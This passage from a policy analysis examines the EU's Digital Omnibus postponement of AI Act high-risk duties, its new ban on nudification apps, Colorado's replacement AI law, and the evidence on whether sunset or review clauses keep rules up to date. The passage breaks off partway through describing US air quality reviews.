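Negotiators had expected a deal in late April, but a dispute over products covered by EU safety law held them up, according to a legal briefing on the website Mondaq. They agreed on 7 May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Abstentions made up more than a quarter of the total, a much larger share than in the committee votes in March. The Council approved the text on 29 June.

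The EU published the regulation on 24 July. EU laws normally enter into force 20 days after publication, which would have been 13 August, too late to stop the high-risk duties from starting. Lawmakers had therefore shortened the wait to three days, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties were due to start. *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a note by the law firm Garrigues, described the timing as "the very last minute".

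### Why lawmakers rejected a flexible start date

The Commission wanted the duties to start once companies had the support they needed. Its mechanism had three steps.

1. The Commission decides that adequate support, such as standards and guidelines, is available.
2. The duties start six months later for standalone high-risk systems and twelve months later for AI in regulated products.
3. If the Commission has not decided in time, the duties start anyway on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

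Parliament and the Council dropped the first two steps and kept the final dates. The table uses invented dates for the Commission's decision to show when the duties would have started under its proposal.

| Commission confirms that support is ready | Standalone systems | AI in products |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
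| 1 October 2027, or never | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Fixed dates in the final law | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under the Commission's mechanism, the duties could have started earlier than they now will, but not later. The mechanism would not have guaranteed that standards were ready in time, because the final dates applied even if they were not. By choosing fixed dates, lawmakers gave companies certainty but lost the chance to protect people sooner.

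Several governments explained why they preferred fixed dates in written comments on a draft of the Council's position in February 2026. Germany thought the Commission's flexible approach risked "adding complexity and prolonging uncertainty". Ireland called fixed dates essential for legal certainty, and Denmark and Estonia also supported them. Under the Commission's approach, a company selling hiring software might have had only six months' notice of when its duties would start. It would have had to budget, hire staff and sign contracts without knowing which year the costs would fall in.

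The Commission would have decided whether the available support, including guidelines it had written itself, was adequate. Germany also wanted clear criteria for this decision and a stronger role for member states in making it. A company that disagreed with the Commission's decision might have challenged it, making the date even less certain.

Companies disagreed about how to set the start date. Niestadt reports that CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for the two fixed dates that lawmakers later chose. SME United, which represents smaller businesses, wanted the start linked to standards and official guidance. Large companies can pay lawyers to interpret a vague requirement, so they can probably manage without standards better than small companies can, as long as they know the date. A known date is less useful to a small company that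 still cannot tell what to do by then.

The fixed dates would serve both groups if the support arrived well before them. In the preamble to the final regulation, lawmakers wrote that, to ensure legal certainty and "avoid further delays", the Commission should have that support ready "in due time", which is weaker than a deadline. Denmark had asked for the guidelines on which systems count as high-risk at least six months before the duties start. Lawmakers kept the Commission's original deadline of 2 February 2026, although it had already passed. They did set new dates for two other sets of guidance. One, on monitoring systems after sale, is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties for standalone systems begin.

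Austria instead proposed that the high-risk duties start on time and fines follow later. In the meantime, authorities could give guidance or order a company to correct a problem. This would have protected people sooner and given companies a reason to keep preparing. But companies would have been legally bound by requirements they had no agreed way of meeting, and customers might have refused to buy systems that nobody could show to be compliant.

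### Why the same amendment added a ban

In the Council, Spain proposed a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. The Commission's proposal had not included one. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Only Parliament and the Council can add to the Act's list of banned practices, and they were already working on the Omnibus.

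The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers child sexual abuse material and realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A company may not sell or release a system in either of two cases:

- The system's intended purpose is to generate such material.
- Users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical changes, and the company lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this.

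The second case matters most for general image generators. Their makers can comply by, for example, filtering requests and outputs and acting on reports of misuse. An organization that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if it does so to make such material, so it is not liable for generating such an image by accident.

Finland opposed adding new bans to the Omnibus, arguing that they would complicate the negotiations and push adoption closer to August, leaving companies less time to plan. Belgium supported the ban but did not want it to delay the rest of the Omnibus. The dispute over product safety law, not the ban, held up the deal in April. Finland's concern was still reasonable, because if the talks had lasted two weeks longer, the high-risk duties could have started before the postponement took effect.

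Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties because companies had no standards to follow. Yet they let the ban start about four months after the law entered into force, even though its requirement for "reasonable and adequate" safeguards is also vague. This difference is defensible because a company can switch off an image feature while it improves its filters, and the harm to victims was already happening. Lawmakers also gave examples of suitable safeguards in the preamble.

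They made a similar choice about the duty to mark AI-generated content. The Commission had proposed six extra months for systems already on the market. Poland called keeping the original August date a "key red line", since unmarked fakes could mislead voters, and Belgium, Greece, Spain and Austria also opposed the extension. Parliament's committees wanted three months, and the final law allows four.

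### What the delay meant for companies and the public

The delay cost companies that had prepared for August 2026 part of their advantage. A provider that had already documented its hiring software and tested it for bias could have sold it as compliant while rivals were still working to comply. Those rivals now have until December 2027. The provider's work keeps most of its value because the central requirements have not changed, though the provider may need to revise it once standards appear.

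Some companies prepared for duties that may never apply to them. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so AI that only improves a product's convenience or performance no longer makes the product high-risk, unless a failure would endanger health or safety. The AI Act's high-risk duties also no longer apply directly to machinery. A manufacturer that waited may therefore have saved money that a more careful competitor spent. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* advised businesses to update their compliance plans, which means more work for those that had already finished them.

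Niestadt reports that the Commission estimated postponing the duties would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. These savings go mainly to companies that had not yet done the work needed to comply. The largest saving in the proposal, €222.75 million, would have come from ending companies' duty to ensure their staff understand AI. The final law still requires companies to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though they need not guarantee any particular level. The total saving will therefore probably be smaller than the Commission's projection of up to €429.5 million a year.

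The proposal did not estimate how much the delay would harm the people these duties protect. For 16 months longer than planned, systems that assess job applicants or people seeking loans will not have to meet the Act's requirements on data quality, human oversight and record-keeping. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but they mostly help people who already suspect that a decision was unfair. The Act's duties are meant to prevent unfair decisions before a system goes into use.

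Some people may never get the protection, because the later start date also exempted more existing systems. Spain warned that exempt systems would escape effective oversight and asked for all of them to comply by August 2030, the deadline for systems meant for public authorities. Lawmakers did not adopt Spain's proposal.

### Was the postponement justified?

Critics objected to the process as well as the result. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the study of costs, benefits and alternatives that normally accompanies a major EU proposal. It argued that the amendments were "technical in nature" and involved no policy options worth comparing. Niestadt points out that the Commission's own guidelines require an assessment when it can choose between alternatives.

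Within four months of negotiations, governments had suggested fixed dates, a shorter delay of 12 months and a delay of fines alone as alternatives to the Commission's option. The Council had replaced that option with one of these. An impact assessment could have compared how many people each option would leave unprotected and for how long. The Commission did publish a staff paper on the proposal's effects, which acknowledged that some compliance costs could be higher than the Commission had estimated before the Act was adopted. That is useful evidence for simplifying the rules, but it does not show which kind of delay was best.

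The main defence of the haste is that the August deadline left no time for a longer process. This is convincing for the Parliament and the Council, which received the proposal less than nine months before the duties were due to start, but less so for the Commission, which could have foreseen the delays and prepared an assessment earlier. Lawmakers could also have passed the postponement alone and dealt with the other changes later. Denmark came close to suggesting this when it wrote that a targeted extension of deadlines should remain the main objective.

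Another objection is that the delay gave industry what it asked for. In the call for evidence, several business representatives asked for later dates for the high-risk rules, while campaign groups and members of the public disputed the need for a delay. Smaller companies mostly wanted guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the German group LobbyControl called the Omnibus "an unprecedented attack on digital rights".

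Industry pressure probably helped put a delay on the agenda, but it did not decide all of the terms. The law sets the exact dates CCIA Europe requested, but this is weak evidence of influence because the Commission had already proposed both as final dates, and governments had their own reasons for wanting certainty. Industry also lost on several points. CCIA Europe wanted a year's extension for marking AI-generated content, but existing systems got four months. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecoms companies, wanted the high-risk duties to wait until a year after standards were in place, apparently with no final date.

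The objection about lost protection is harder to answer. Before the proposal came out, civil society groups and trade unions called for a halt to "any attempts to reopen" the AI Act and other digital laws. The European consumer organization BEUC opposed the delay and several permanent changes, including one that would end providers' duty to register systems they have judged not to be high-risk despite their use in a high-risk area. The EU's data protection authorities accepted the proposal's general aim but also opposed ending this duty. Lawmakers largely sided with the critics on this point and kept a simplified form of registration.

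The two members who led Parliament's work defended the result differently in its press release on the vote. Michael McNamara, a liberal from Ireland, said the aim was legal certainty and that the law preserved "the AI Act's architecture". Arba Kokalari, a conservative from Sweden, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". A company that heard McNamara would expect the duties to start in December 2027, while one that heard Kokalari might reasonably wonder whether another pause would follow.

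Some delay was justified, because high-risk duties without standards or functioning authorities would have brought large costs and uneven protection. The case for the delay lawmakers chose is weaker. Nobody published a comparison with Austria's option, which would have kept the duties in force, and the new law does little to ensure that the institutions responsible for the first delay finish their work this time.

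### Colorado replaced its law before it applied

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in the United States in 2024, but the law has never applied. Like the EU's high-risk rules, it covered systems used in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and health care.

| Date | What happened | Start date after this step |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Governor Jared Polis signed the law, with reservations | February 2026 |
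| 2025 | Lawmakers failed to agree on a rewrite and passed only a delay | 30 June 2026 |
| 27 April 2026 | A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement | 30 June 2026, but not enforceable |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signed a replacement | 1 January 2027 |

Polis had asked the legislature to revise the law before it took effect, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). When lawmakers could not agree in either their regular session or a special session, they postponed the law's effective date by a few months, which also extended the deadline for a rewrite. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that the court order came while a legal challenge was pending.

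The replacement is narrower than the 2024 law. It focuses on telling people when automated tools influence a decision and giving them certain rights, and it drops the requirement for bias audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that lawmakers had removed many important safety and testing requirements while delaying the law again. Any company that had set up bias audits to comply with the 2024 law had prepared for a requirement that was later dropped.

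The debates in the EU and Colorado also influenced each other, or at least reflected similar concerns. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the EU's agreement to delay the AI Act among the signs of growing concern about over-regulation at the time of Colorado's rewrite. The EU deal came only a week before Polis signed, so it can hardly have caused the rewrite.

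As of 20 November 2026, Colorado's new AI law was still due to start on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). A legal challenge by xAI might delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado's attorney general published draft rules for the new law on 6 October 2026, less than three months before it starts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for the duties under those rules to begin at least twelve months after the final version (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw replied that the offer gives businesses "nothing concrete to plan against" because it does not bind future decisions. EPIC and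 two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

Crenshaw's criticism is relevant to Austria's idea of delaying only the fines. Companies can't easily plan around an official's promise of leniency, but Austria wanted to set the date for fines in the law itself. That would have given them a firm date without suspending the duties.

### Does one postponement make people expect another?

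There is a good reason to think so. Suppose a company can save €100,000 by putting off its preparations if lawmakers postpone a duty, but will have to spend an extra €400,000 on rushed work if they don't. Waiting pays on average if the chance *p* of a postponement satisfies

*p* × 100,000 > (1 − *p*) × 400,000,

which means a chance above 80 percent. Before the first postponement, few companies would have put the chance that high. Afterwards, more of them might. The expectation can then help to fulfil itself, because if many companies wait, lawmakers will face a market that is not ready and will find it harder to keep the date.

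Colorado is the best evidence for this pattern, since a first delay led to a second and then to requests for a third. But the delays have other explanations. The governor wanted changes from the start, and the first delay was openly meant to allow time for a rewrite. The Chamber based its latest request on the rules arriving late, and did not argue that earlier delays had led companies to expect another. Colorado's history shows that a postponement that leaves the underlying dispute unsettled is likely to need another, but not how much companies' expectations contributed.

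EU lawmakers evidently saw the danger, since they wrote in the regulation itself of avoiding "further delays". The original cause of the postponement also remains. *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*, a newsletter from the compliance company iubenda, reports that the Commission extended its consultation on classifying high-risk systems to 23 July 2026, ten days before the duties were originally due to start. If standards are late again, companies can make the same argument in 2027 that succeeded in 2026.

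The first new date in the Omnibus, 2 December 2026 for the nudification ban, arrived without another postponement. This is only weak evidence that the later dates will hold, because few companies would campaign openly for more time to sell such apps. The high-risk duties will be a much better test. If a second amendment took as long as the Digital Omnibus did, the Commission would have to propose it by late March 2027 for it to enter into force before the duties for standalone systems start. If there is no proposal by then, companies will have more reason to trust the date, although lawmakers have shown that they can finish with only days to spare.

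## Do review clauses and sunset clauses work?

EU lawmakers rushed to finish the Digital Omnibus before the high-risk duties started, whereas the Commission could publish its first annual review of the AI Act late without any effect on the Act. The Omnibus also mattered far more to companies than the review, so the comparison proves little. But it illustrates the idea behind sunset clauses that people take a deadline more seriously when missing it has consequences.

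### Who benefits when nobody acts

If nobody acts, a rule with a review clause continues and a rule with a sunset clause ends. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, pointed out that this default is the only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws, but that it matters a great deal because legislation is so hard to pass.

Suppose that opponents of a US federal law control the Senate but not the House of Representatives. They cannot repeal a permanent law, because the House will not agree, but if the law has a sunset clause, they can end it by refusing to vote for renewal. The law's supporters then have to bargain, and they may accept a weaker version to avoid losing it altogether.

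The expected fight over renewal also changes the first vote. Gersen starts from a simplified case in which a law brings a group benefits worth *v* each year, and the group values each later year at a fraction δ of the year before. A permanent law is then worth *v*/(1 − δ). A law that lasts *n* years is worth

*v*(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ).

If the annual discount factor δ is 0.9, a five-year law is worth about 41 percent as much as a permanent one, assuming nobody renews the first or repeals the second. Interest groups can therefore be expected to spend less on winning or blocking a temporary law, which can make such a law easier to pass. The legislature in office when the law expires bears much of the political burden.

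Gersen's main argument for temporary laws is that lawmakers know more at the second vote than at the first, so they are more likely to choose well. This helps most when they first acted under great uncertainty, or when a recent disaster had led the public to overestimate a danger. He thought temporary laws should be the normal choice for newly recognized risks, but added that the advantage may disappear if lawmakers examine a law less carefully because they know it is temporary.

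*Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011) argued that sunset clauses do not generally give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that they harm the political process. The US tax cuts of 2017 show one way they can do harm. Expiry dates reduced the projected cost of the cuts from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, according to *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022). Critics said the dates hid the true cost, because a later Congress would probably renew the cuts. In 2025 Congress made most of the cuts for individuals permanent.

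Expiry dates also make rules less predictable, but Ranchordas (2015) argued in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society, and that this can provide enough certainty in the long run. Her argument also covers experimental laws, which try out a rule for a fixed period before lawmakers decide whether to keep it. For some new technologies, she would have regulators wait until they know more before making any rule, even a temporary one.

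A company can plan for a fixed expiry date, though it cannot know whether lawmakers will renew the rule. Planning is harder when expiry depends on an event. Gangur (2025), in *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses*, classifies such clauses mainly by how much legal certainty they provide. The flexible start date that the Commission first proposed for the high-risk duties made planning difficult in a similar way.

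### Does an expiry date make people more willing to accept a law?

Supporters of sunset clauses often say the clauses help opponents compromise, because anyone who dislikes a law gets a second chance to defeat it. Underhill and Ayres tested this on 1,639 US adults in autumn 2019. Each person read a proposed law on either drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The researchers randomly varied the law's slant (liberal, conservative or neutral) and its sunset clause (none, a fixed expiry date or an expiry that depended on an evaluation).

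In an experiment by Underhill and Ayres, sunset clauses did not raise overall support for laws. The clauses made liberals more willing to support conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. Underhill and Ayres called this a "sucker" effect because only one side compromised. They suggested several explanations, including that liberals cared more about the goals of these particular laws, but the experiment could not establish which was right.

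The participants were members of the public reading short descriptions, and legislators bargaining over a real bill may behave differently. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that an expiry date would make opponents of an AI law accept it.

### How well do the EU's review clauses work?

EU lawmakers routinely use review clauses. *Review clauses in EU legislation* (Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke, 2024), a study for the European Parliament's research service, found them in 178 of the 240 laws that Parliament and the Council adopted together between January 2022 and September 2024. They were much rarer in emergency measures, although lawmakers had the least time to think those laws through. Of 37 such measures, 28 had no review requirement.

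The study does not examine whether the Commission carried out the reviews. The best evidence on that comes from an older report, the European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018), which examined 133 reviews due between 2013 and 2016 from four Commission departments.

| What the auditors checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the Commission finish on time? | 69 of 85 reviews were late, by just over a year on average |
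| Did the review give a clear outcome or next steps? | 79 of 88 did |
| Did Parliament react within six months? | To 17 of 77 reports |
| Did the Council react within six months? | To 27 of 77 reports |
| Did the Commission use earlier reviews when it assessed new proposals? | In 23 of 29 assessments |

The Commission rarely explained the delays to Parliament and the Council. Some delays were outside its control, because member states had been slow to apply the law or report on it. The auditors acknowledged that lawmakers could use a report more than six months after publication, so the low numbers for Parliament and the Council do not mean they ignored all the other reports.

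A review can identify a serious problem without leading anyone to fix it. In a November 2013 review of the rules for approving motor vehicles, the European Commission acknowledged that the official emissions test might not represent real driving, so cars could pollute more on the road than the limits allowed. The Commission's impact assessment for a new proposal on vehicle emissions, published two months later, did not take this finding into account. The Dieselgate scandal, over carmakers cheating in emissions tests, broke in September 2015.

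An expiry date would have forced lawmakers to return to the vehicle rules, but it might have left cars with no emissions limits if they could not agree. The reviewers had found the problem early enough, but the process then failed because the Commission had no duty to respond to their findings.

### US states ended small boards and kept most of the rest

Colorado passed the first modern state sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1981, according to Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States*. Most of these laws apply to government agencies and licensing boards, such as those that regulate barbers or nurses, and set an expiry date every four to twelve years.

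Texas has one of the best-known systems. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) describes how it works.

1. The agency evaluates itself.
2. Staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission independently analyze its performance, its costs and whether the state still needs it.
3. The commission holds public hearings and recommends that the legislature keep, reform or abolish the agency.
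4. The legislature votes. If it does nothing, the agency closes.

By January 1989, states had ended about 325 bodies this way. Daniels reports that Florida had abolished 90 agencies but created 104 new ones. Twelve of the 36 states that had passed sunset laws had repealed or suspended them. Most of these had weak legislatures, often with part-time members and few staff.

*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) collected 505 more recent reviews from 11 states. The states ended 104 (21 percent) of the boards or laws they reviewed. But 79 of these were in Ohio, which reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the share falls to about 11 percent.

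Sunset reviews seem to produce more reforms than closures. In a sample of 15 reports, Baugus and Bose found seven renewals with significant changes or recommendations, five without significant changes, two closures and one deferral. They call the sample "nonscientific", and it is too small to give a reliable rate. In one case, Maryland abolished its board for electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current, but continued to regulate the profession at lower cost through a committee under the nursing board.

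It is less clear whether the reviews save money overall. Baugus and Bose cite an estimate that Texas saved $27 for every dollar it spent on them, but also a study that found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. In a survey summarized in an Alaska Legislature committee file, two thirds of respondents from states with sunset laws thought efficiency and accountability had improved. The survey came from Common Cause, which had helped lead the campaign for these laws.

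A newer study is more favourable to sunset clauses. It compares changes in US states that adopted sunsets with changes in states that did not, using data from 1963 to 2022, according to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a summary by Quandt, one of the study's two authors, reports that sunsets for agencies produced the most consistent gains. Sunsets for individual rules helped only when legislators reviewed the rules seriously and the rules really would lapse without a vote. Quandt works for the Cicero Institute, an advocacy group, and the study measures economic effects, so it does not show whether the public remained as well protected.

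### Australia's regulations expire after ten years

Australia is a closer comparison for AI rules because its expiry dates apply to regulations. Since 2003, most federal regulations and similar instruments have expired about ten years after registration unless the government remade them. According to the Federal Register of Legislation's *Lists of Sunsetting Legislative Instruments*, the Attorney-General must give Parliament a list of expiring instruments about 18 months before they expire.

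Argument's *Is 'Sunsetting' Limping Off into the Sunset?* reports that an official review in 2017 counted 2,024 instruments that had appeared on these lists. The government had let 413 expire, repealed 340 and replaced 462. Some of the remaining 809 had presumably not reached their expiry date, and the government had postponed the expiry of others or exempted them.

| | Ended | Kept or replaced |
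|---|---|---|
| 11 US states, 505 reviews | 104 (21%) | 401 (79%), with or without changes |
| 15 US reports, small sample | 2 | 5 without significant changes, 7 with changes or recommendations; 1 deferred |
| Australia, 2,024 instruments | 753 (37%) | 462 replaced (23%), some without changes; 809 others |

This is good evidence that automatic expiry removes old rules, since the government repealed or gave up more than a third of the instruments, but weaker evidence that the remaining rules improved. Argument, who advised a Senate committee on these regulations, describes a workplace safety code for the maritime industry that was due to expire on 1 April 2017. Nine days before that date, the minister remade the code, which ran to more than 200 pages, without changing its content, because a working group had not finished its review.

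The government has also exempted some of its most important regulations. In 2016 it exempted the Migration Regulations, which determine who can get a visa, arguing that remaking them would be expensive and create uncertainty for millions of visa holders. It exempted the Corporations Regulations in 2017. In both cases the government said it already kept the regulations up to date. Argument replied that if this were true, remaking them should take little work.

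Governments can also avoid a sunset clause by postponing the expiry date. One instrument in the Federal Register of Legislation was due to expire in 2020, but the government moved the date to 2025 and then to 2027. A company bound by such a rule has reason to treat the expiry date as provisional, just as companies in the EU may now doubt the AI Act's start dates.

Expiry worked best for rules that little depended on. Gersen cites a similar complaint that the early US sunset laws abolished only trivial regulations that legislatures would probably have repealed anyway. Removing such regulations still has some value, because people no longer have to check whether an old rule applies to them.

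### Which AI rules have an expiry date?

Few AI rules adopted or proposed in 2025 and 2026 would end a company's duties on a set date. Most of their expiry dates apply to an official's power or to an exemption from the rules.

| Provision | Status | What expires | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act | In force since 2024; extended in 2025 | A duty to tell people in some cases that they are dealing with generative AI | July 2027, originally May 2025 |
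| Commission's original powers to adopt delegated acts under the AI Act | In force | A power | July 2029, but renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| AI Act exemption for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | In force | An exemption | 2 August 2030 |
| SANDBOX Act, a US Senate bill from September 2025 | Proposed | Waivers that exempt AI companies from federal rules | After two years, renewable up to ten |
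| Obernolte and Trahan's draft federal law | Proposed June 2026 | A ban on state AI laws | After three years |

Utah's law is the clearest example of a duty with a sunset clause. In spring 2025, shortly before it was due to expire, lawmakers extended it by about two years and narrowed its disclosure duty. This fits the theory well, since the deadline made them return to the law after a year's experience. But they could have narrowed the duty without a deadline, so the sunset clause may not have caused that change.

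A temporary ban on state AI laws exempts companies from those laws until the ban ends and states can enforce them again. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban, which the Senate then removed by 99 votes to 1. A three-year ban would do less damage if it proved a mistake. But Congress could extend it, and states may put off writing laws that they would have to wait years to enforce.

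The EU's delegated powers barely have a sunset. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), in a study of sunset clauses for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, distinguish clauses under which a measure expires automatically from those that depend on the legislature's positive or negative authorization. The Commission needs only negative authorization, which means it keeps its powers unless Parliament or the Council objects, and the end date does not force either of them to decide.

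### What happens under each design

The table compares what happens by default when a review is late, when the reviewer recommends no change, and when the people who must decide cannot agree.

| Design | Example | Late | No change recommended | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review clause | Canada's Directive; the AI Act's annual review | Rule continues | Rule continues | Rule continues |
| Sunset clause that requires a vote | Utah's AI law; state programmes in Washington | Rule ends, unless lawmakers vote without the review | Rule ends, unless lawmakers vote to renew it | Rule ends |
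| Automatic expiry of regulations | Australia | Rule ends, unless the government postpones the date or remakes the rule | Government must still remake the rule | Rule ends, unless the government postpones the date |
| Power that renews automatically | Commission's delegated powers | Power continues | Power continues | Power continues |
| Exemption with an end date | Older AI systems meant for EU public authorities | Duties start | Duties start, unless lawmakers extend the exemption | Duties start |

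Some sunset clauses give lawmakers time to restore a programme they let lapse by accident. In Washington State, a programme ends on its sunset date if the legislature does not act, but the underlying laws are not repealed for another year, according to JLARC, the legislature's audit committee.

A sunset clause requires lawmakers to spend time on a rule even when everyone agrees it is working. Baugus and Bose estimate that completing a review of one US board and acting on it can take from several hundred to several thousand hours of work. A legislature with many AI rules to renew would probably renew them quickly without really examining them, as happened with Australia's maritime code.

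### Should duties on AI companies expire?

Supporters of expiry can point out that AI rules become obsolete unusually quickly and that nobody has to remove them when they do. For example, no review has to cover the AI Act's computing threshold until 2029. If the threshold expired every three years, the Commission would have to justify keeping it or choose a better one, and companies would no longer have to follow one that had stopped indicating danger. Gersen's argument about uncertainty also applies strongly here, because lawmakers cannot forecast the abilities of the models they are regulating.

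The case against sunset clauses is that a duty could lapse just when people need it more. A five-year testing duty that started in 2027 would end in 2032, when the models it covers will almost certainly be far more capable. Opponents could end it by preventing a vote on renewal, without having to show that the danger had passed. The US ban on certain assault weapons ended this way in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it, despite proposals to make it permanent. AI companies have the money to fight a renewal, and Congress has struggled to pass any broad AI law.

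A company may also prepare less thoroughly for a duty that could soon end. Suppose it can meet a testing duty either by building its own system for €1 million, with no running costs, or by paying outside testers €300,000 a year. The duty expires in two years, and the company thinks there is a chance *q* that lawmakers will then renew it for a long time. If it uses outside testers first and builds the system only after a renewal, it expects to pay

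€600,000 + *q* × €1,000,000.

Building now is cheaper only if the probability of renewal, *q*, is above 40 percent. A company that thinks renewal is less likely than that will obey the rule but put off the lasting investment. If enforcement is weak, it may ignore the duty until it expires. The US and Australian figures count boards and regulations, so they do not measure how often companies delay investment or ignore a duty.

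For duties that protect people from serious harm, the evidence favours review clauses over sunset clauses. Review clauses usually fail because the report comes late and nobody acts on it, so an outdated rule stays in place. This can be harmful, as the vehicle emissions rules showed, but lawmakers can still correct the rule later. When a sunset clause fails, the protection disappears, and its supporters need a new majority to bring it back. Sunset clauses have shown few benefits that would justify that risk. They have mostly removed minor bodies and old regulations, and governments have tended to exempt or hurriedly renew the rules that mattered most.

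Letting an exemption expire, by contrast, increases protection. Companies that want to keep the exemption must persuade lawmakers to renew it, and they usually have the means to make their case. An end date, as Spain proposed, would therefore suit the AI Act's exemption for older high-risk systems used by private companies.

The argument for sunsets also applies to powers that officials could abuse. *The Virtues of Sunset Clauses in Relation to Constitutional Authority* argues for sunsets when one institution transfers authority to another, because renewal is an occasion to evaluate how the second institution has used it. Molloy and colleagues report that legislatures also relied on sunsets during the COVID-19 pandemic, mainly to ensure that restrictions lasted no longer than necessary. But legislatures often renew such powers too. Congress set an expiry date for parts of the USA PATRIOT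 Act, its main response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then renewed most of them in 2006, after what Gersen describes as a particularly intense debate.

Technical details such as the computing threshold fall in between. An expiry date could push officials to update them, but only if the law specifies what replaces an expired figure. If the AI Act's threshold expired without a replacement, the Commission would have to designate the most capable models one by one, which would make the rules less predictable.

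## How often should a rule be reviewed, and what should trigger a review?

Under a review clause, an outdated rule stays in force until someone corrects it. A simple calculation suggests that the time it takes to turn a review into a new rule matters more than the interval between reviews.

### How old is the evidence behind a rule?

Suppose that reviews start every *T* months, that reviewers collect all their evidence at the start, and that each review leads to a change that comes into force *L* months later. On the day a new version takes effect, its evidence is *L* months old. When the next version replaces it, the evidence is *L* + *T* months old. On average, the evidence behind the current rule is therefore

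*L* + *T*/2

months old. This is an illustration, not a measurement of any real rule. The table compares a delay of 18 months, roughly what Canada needed for its first amendments, with a delay of nine.

| Reviews start every | Average age, 18-month delay | Average age, 9-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 21 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 15 months |
| 24 months | 30 months | 21 months |

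With an 18-month delay, moving from two-yearly to six-monthly reviews quadruples the number of reviews but cuts the average age by less than a third, from 30 months to 21. Halving the delay also cuts the average age to 21 months, without extra reviews.

The 21-month figure also depends on overlapping reviews. Officials would have three underway at any time, each of a text that earlier reviews were about to change. If they have to finish one review before starting the next, they can start at most one every 18 months, and the average age cannot fall below 27 months. Shortening the delay then helps even more, because the next review can also start sooner.

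Real rules may rest on more recent evidence than the formula suggests, since reviewers can add late findings and a review that confirms the existing text needs no amendment. But transition periods lengthen the delay for people who deal with existing systems, by a year if those systems get an extra year to comply.

AI can change a lot in that time. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, humans could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz, who also reports 79 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A rule that came into force that November after an 18-month delay would have been based on evidence from May 2025, ten months before the test launched.

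A two-year review interval may be good enough for rules about old benefits systems, because a higher test score does not make those systems more dangerous. Rules about the newest models would still rest on evidence at least 18 months old, even with constant reviews, unless officials also shortened the delay.

Frequent reviews are worthwhile when changes can take effect quickly. If a change takes one month to take effect, moving from two-yearly to quarterly reviews cuts a rule's average age from 13 months to two and a half. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes quarterly or six-monthly reviews of public bodies' arrangements for governing AI. This could work for internal instructions that a manager can change within weeks. But Xavier has not tested the proposal, and Canada fell well behind its own six-monthly schedule.

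### Planned adaptation

Reviewing a rule more often does little good if the reviewers have no new evidence. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for US government programmes that both revised their rules and produced the knowledge to revise them well, which they called planned adaptation. A programme qualified if it had committed in advance to re-examine a rule from scratch and made a systematic effort to gather new facts for the review.

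McCray and colleagues examined 32 initiatives, of which five qualified. They excluded more than half because they could not confirm that the agency had carried out the initiative or made substantive changes to its rules. These included six promises to review rules every two, three or five years. In other cases, agencies changed rules without studying their effects, or studied the effects but did not change the rules. The federal highway safety agency published a series of reports on how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used the reports to adjust a rule.

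The most developed of the five programmes sets US air quality standards. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review each standard every five years, in three steps.

1. The agency's research staff summarize the evidence on a pollutant's health effects.
2. A committee of outside scientists checks the summary.
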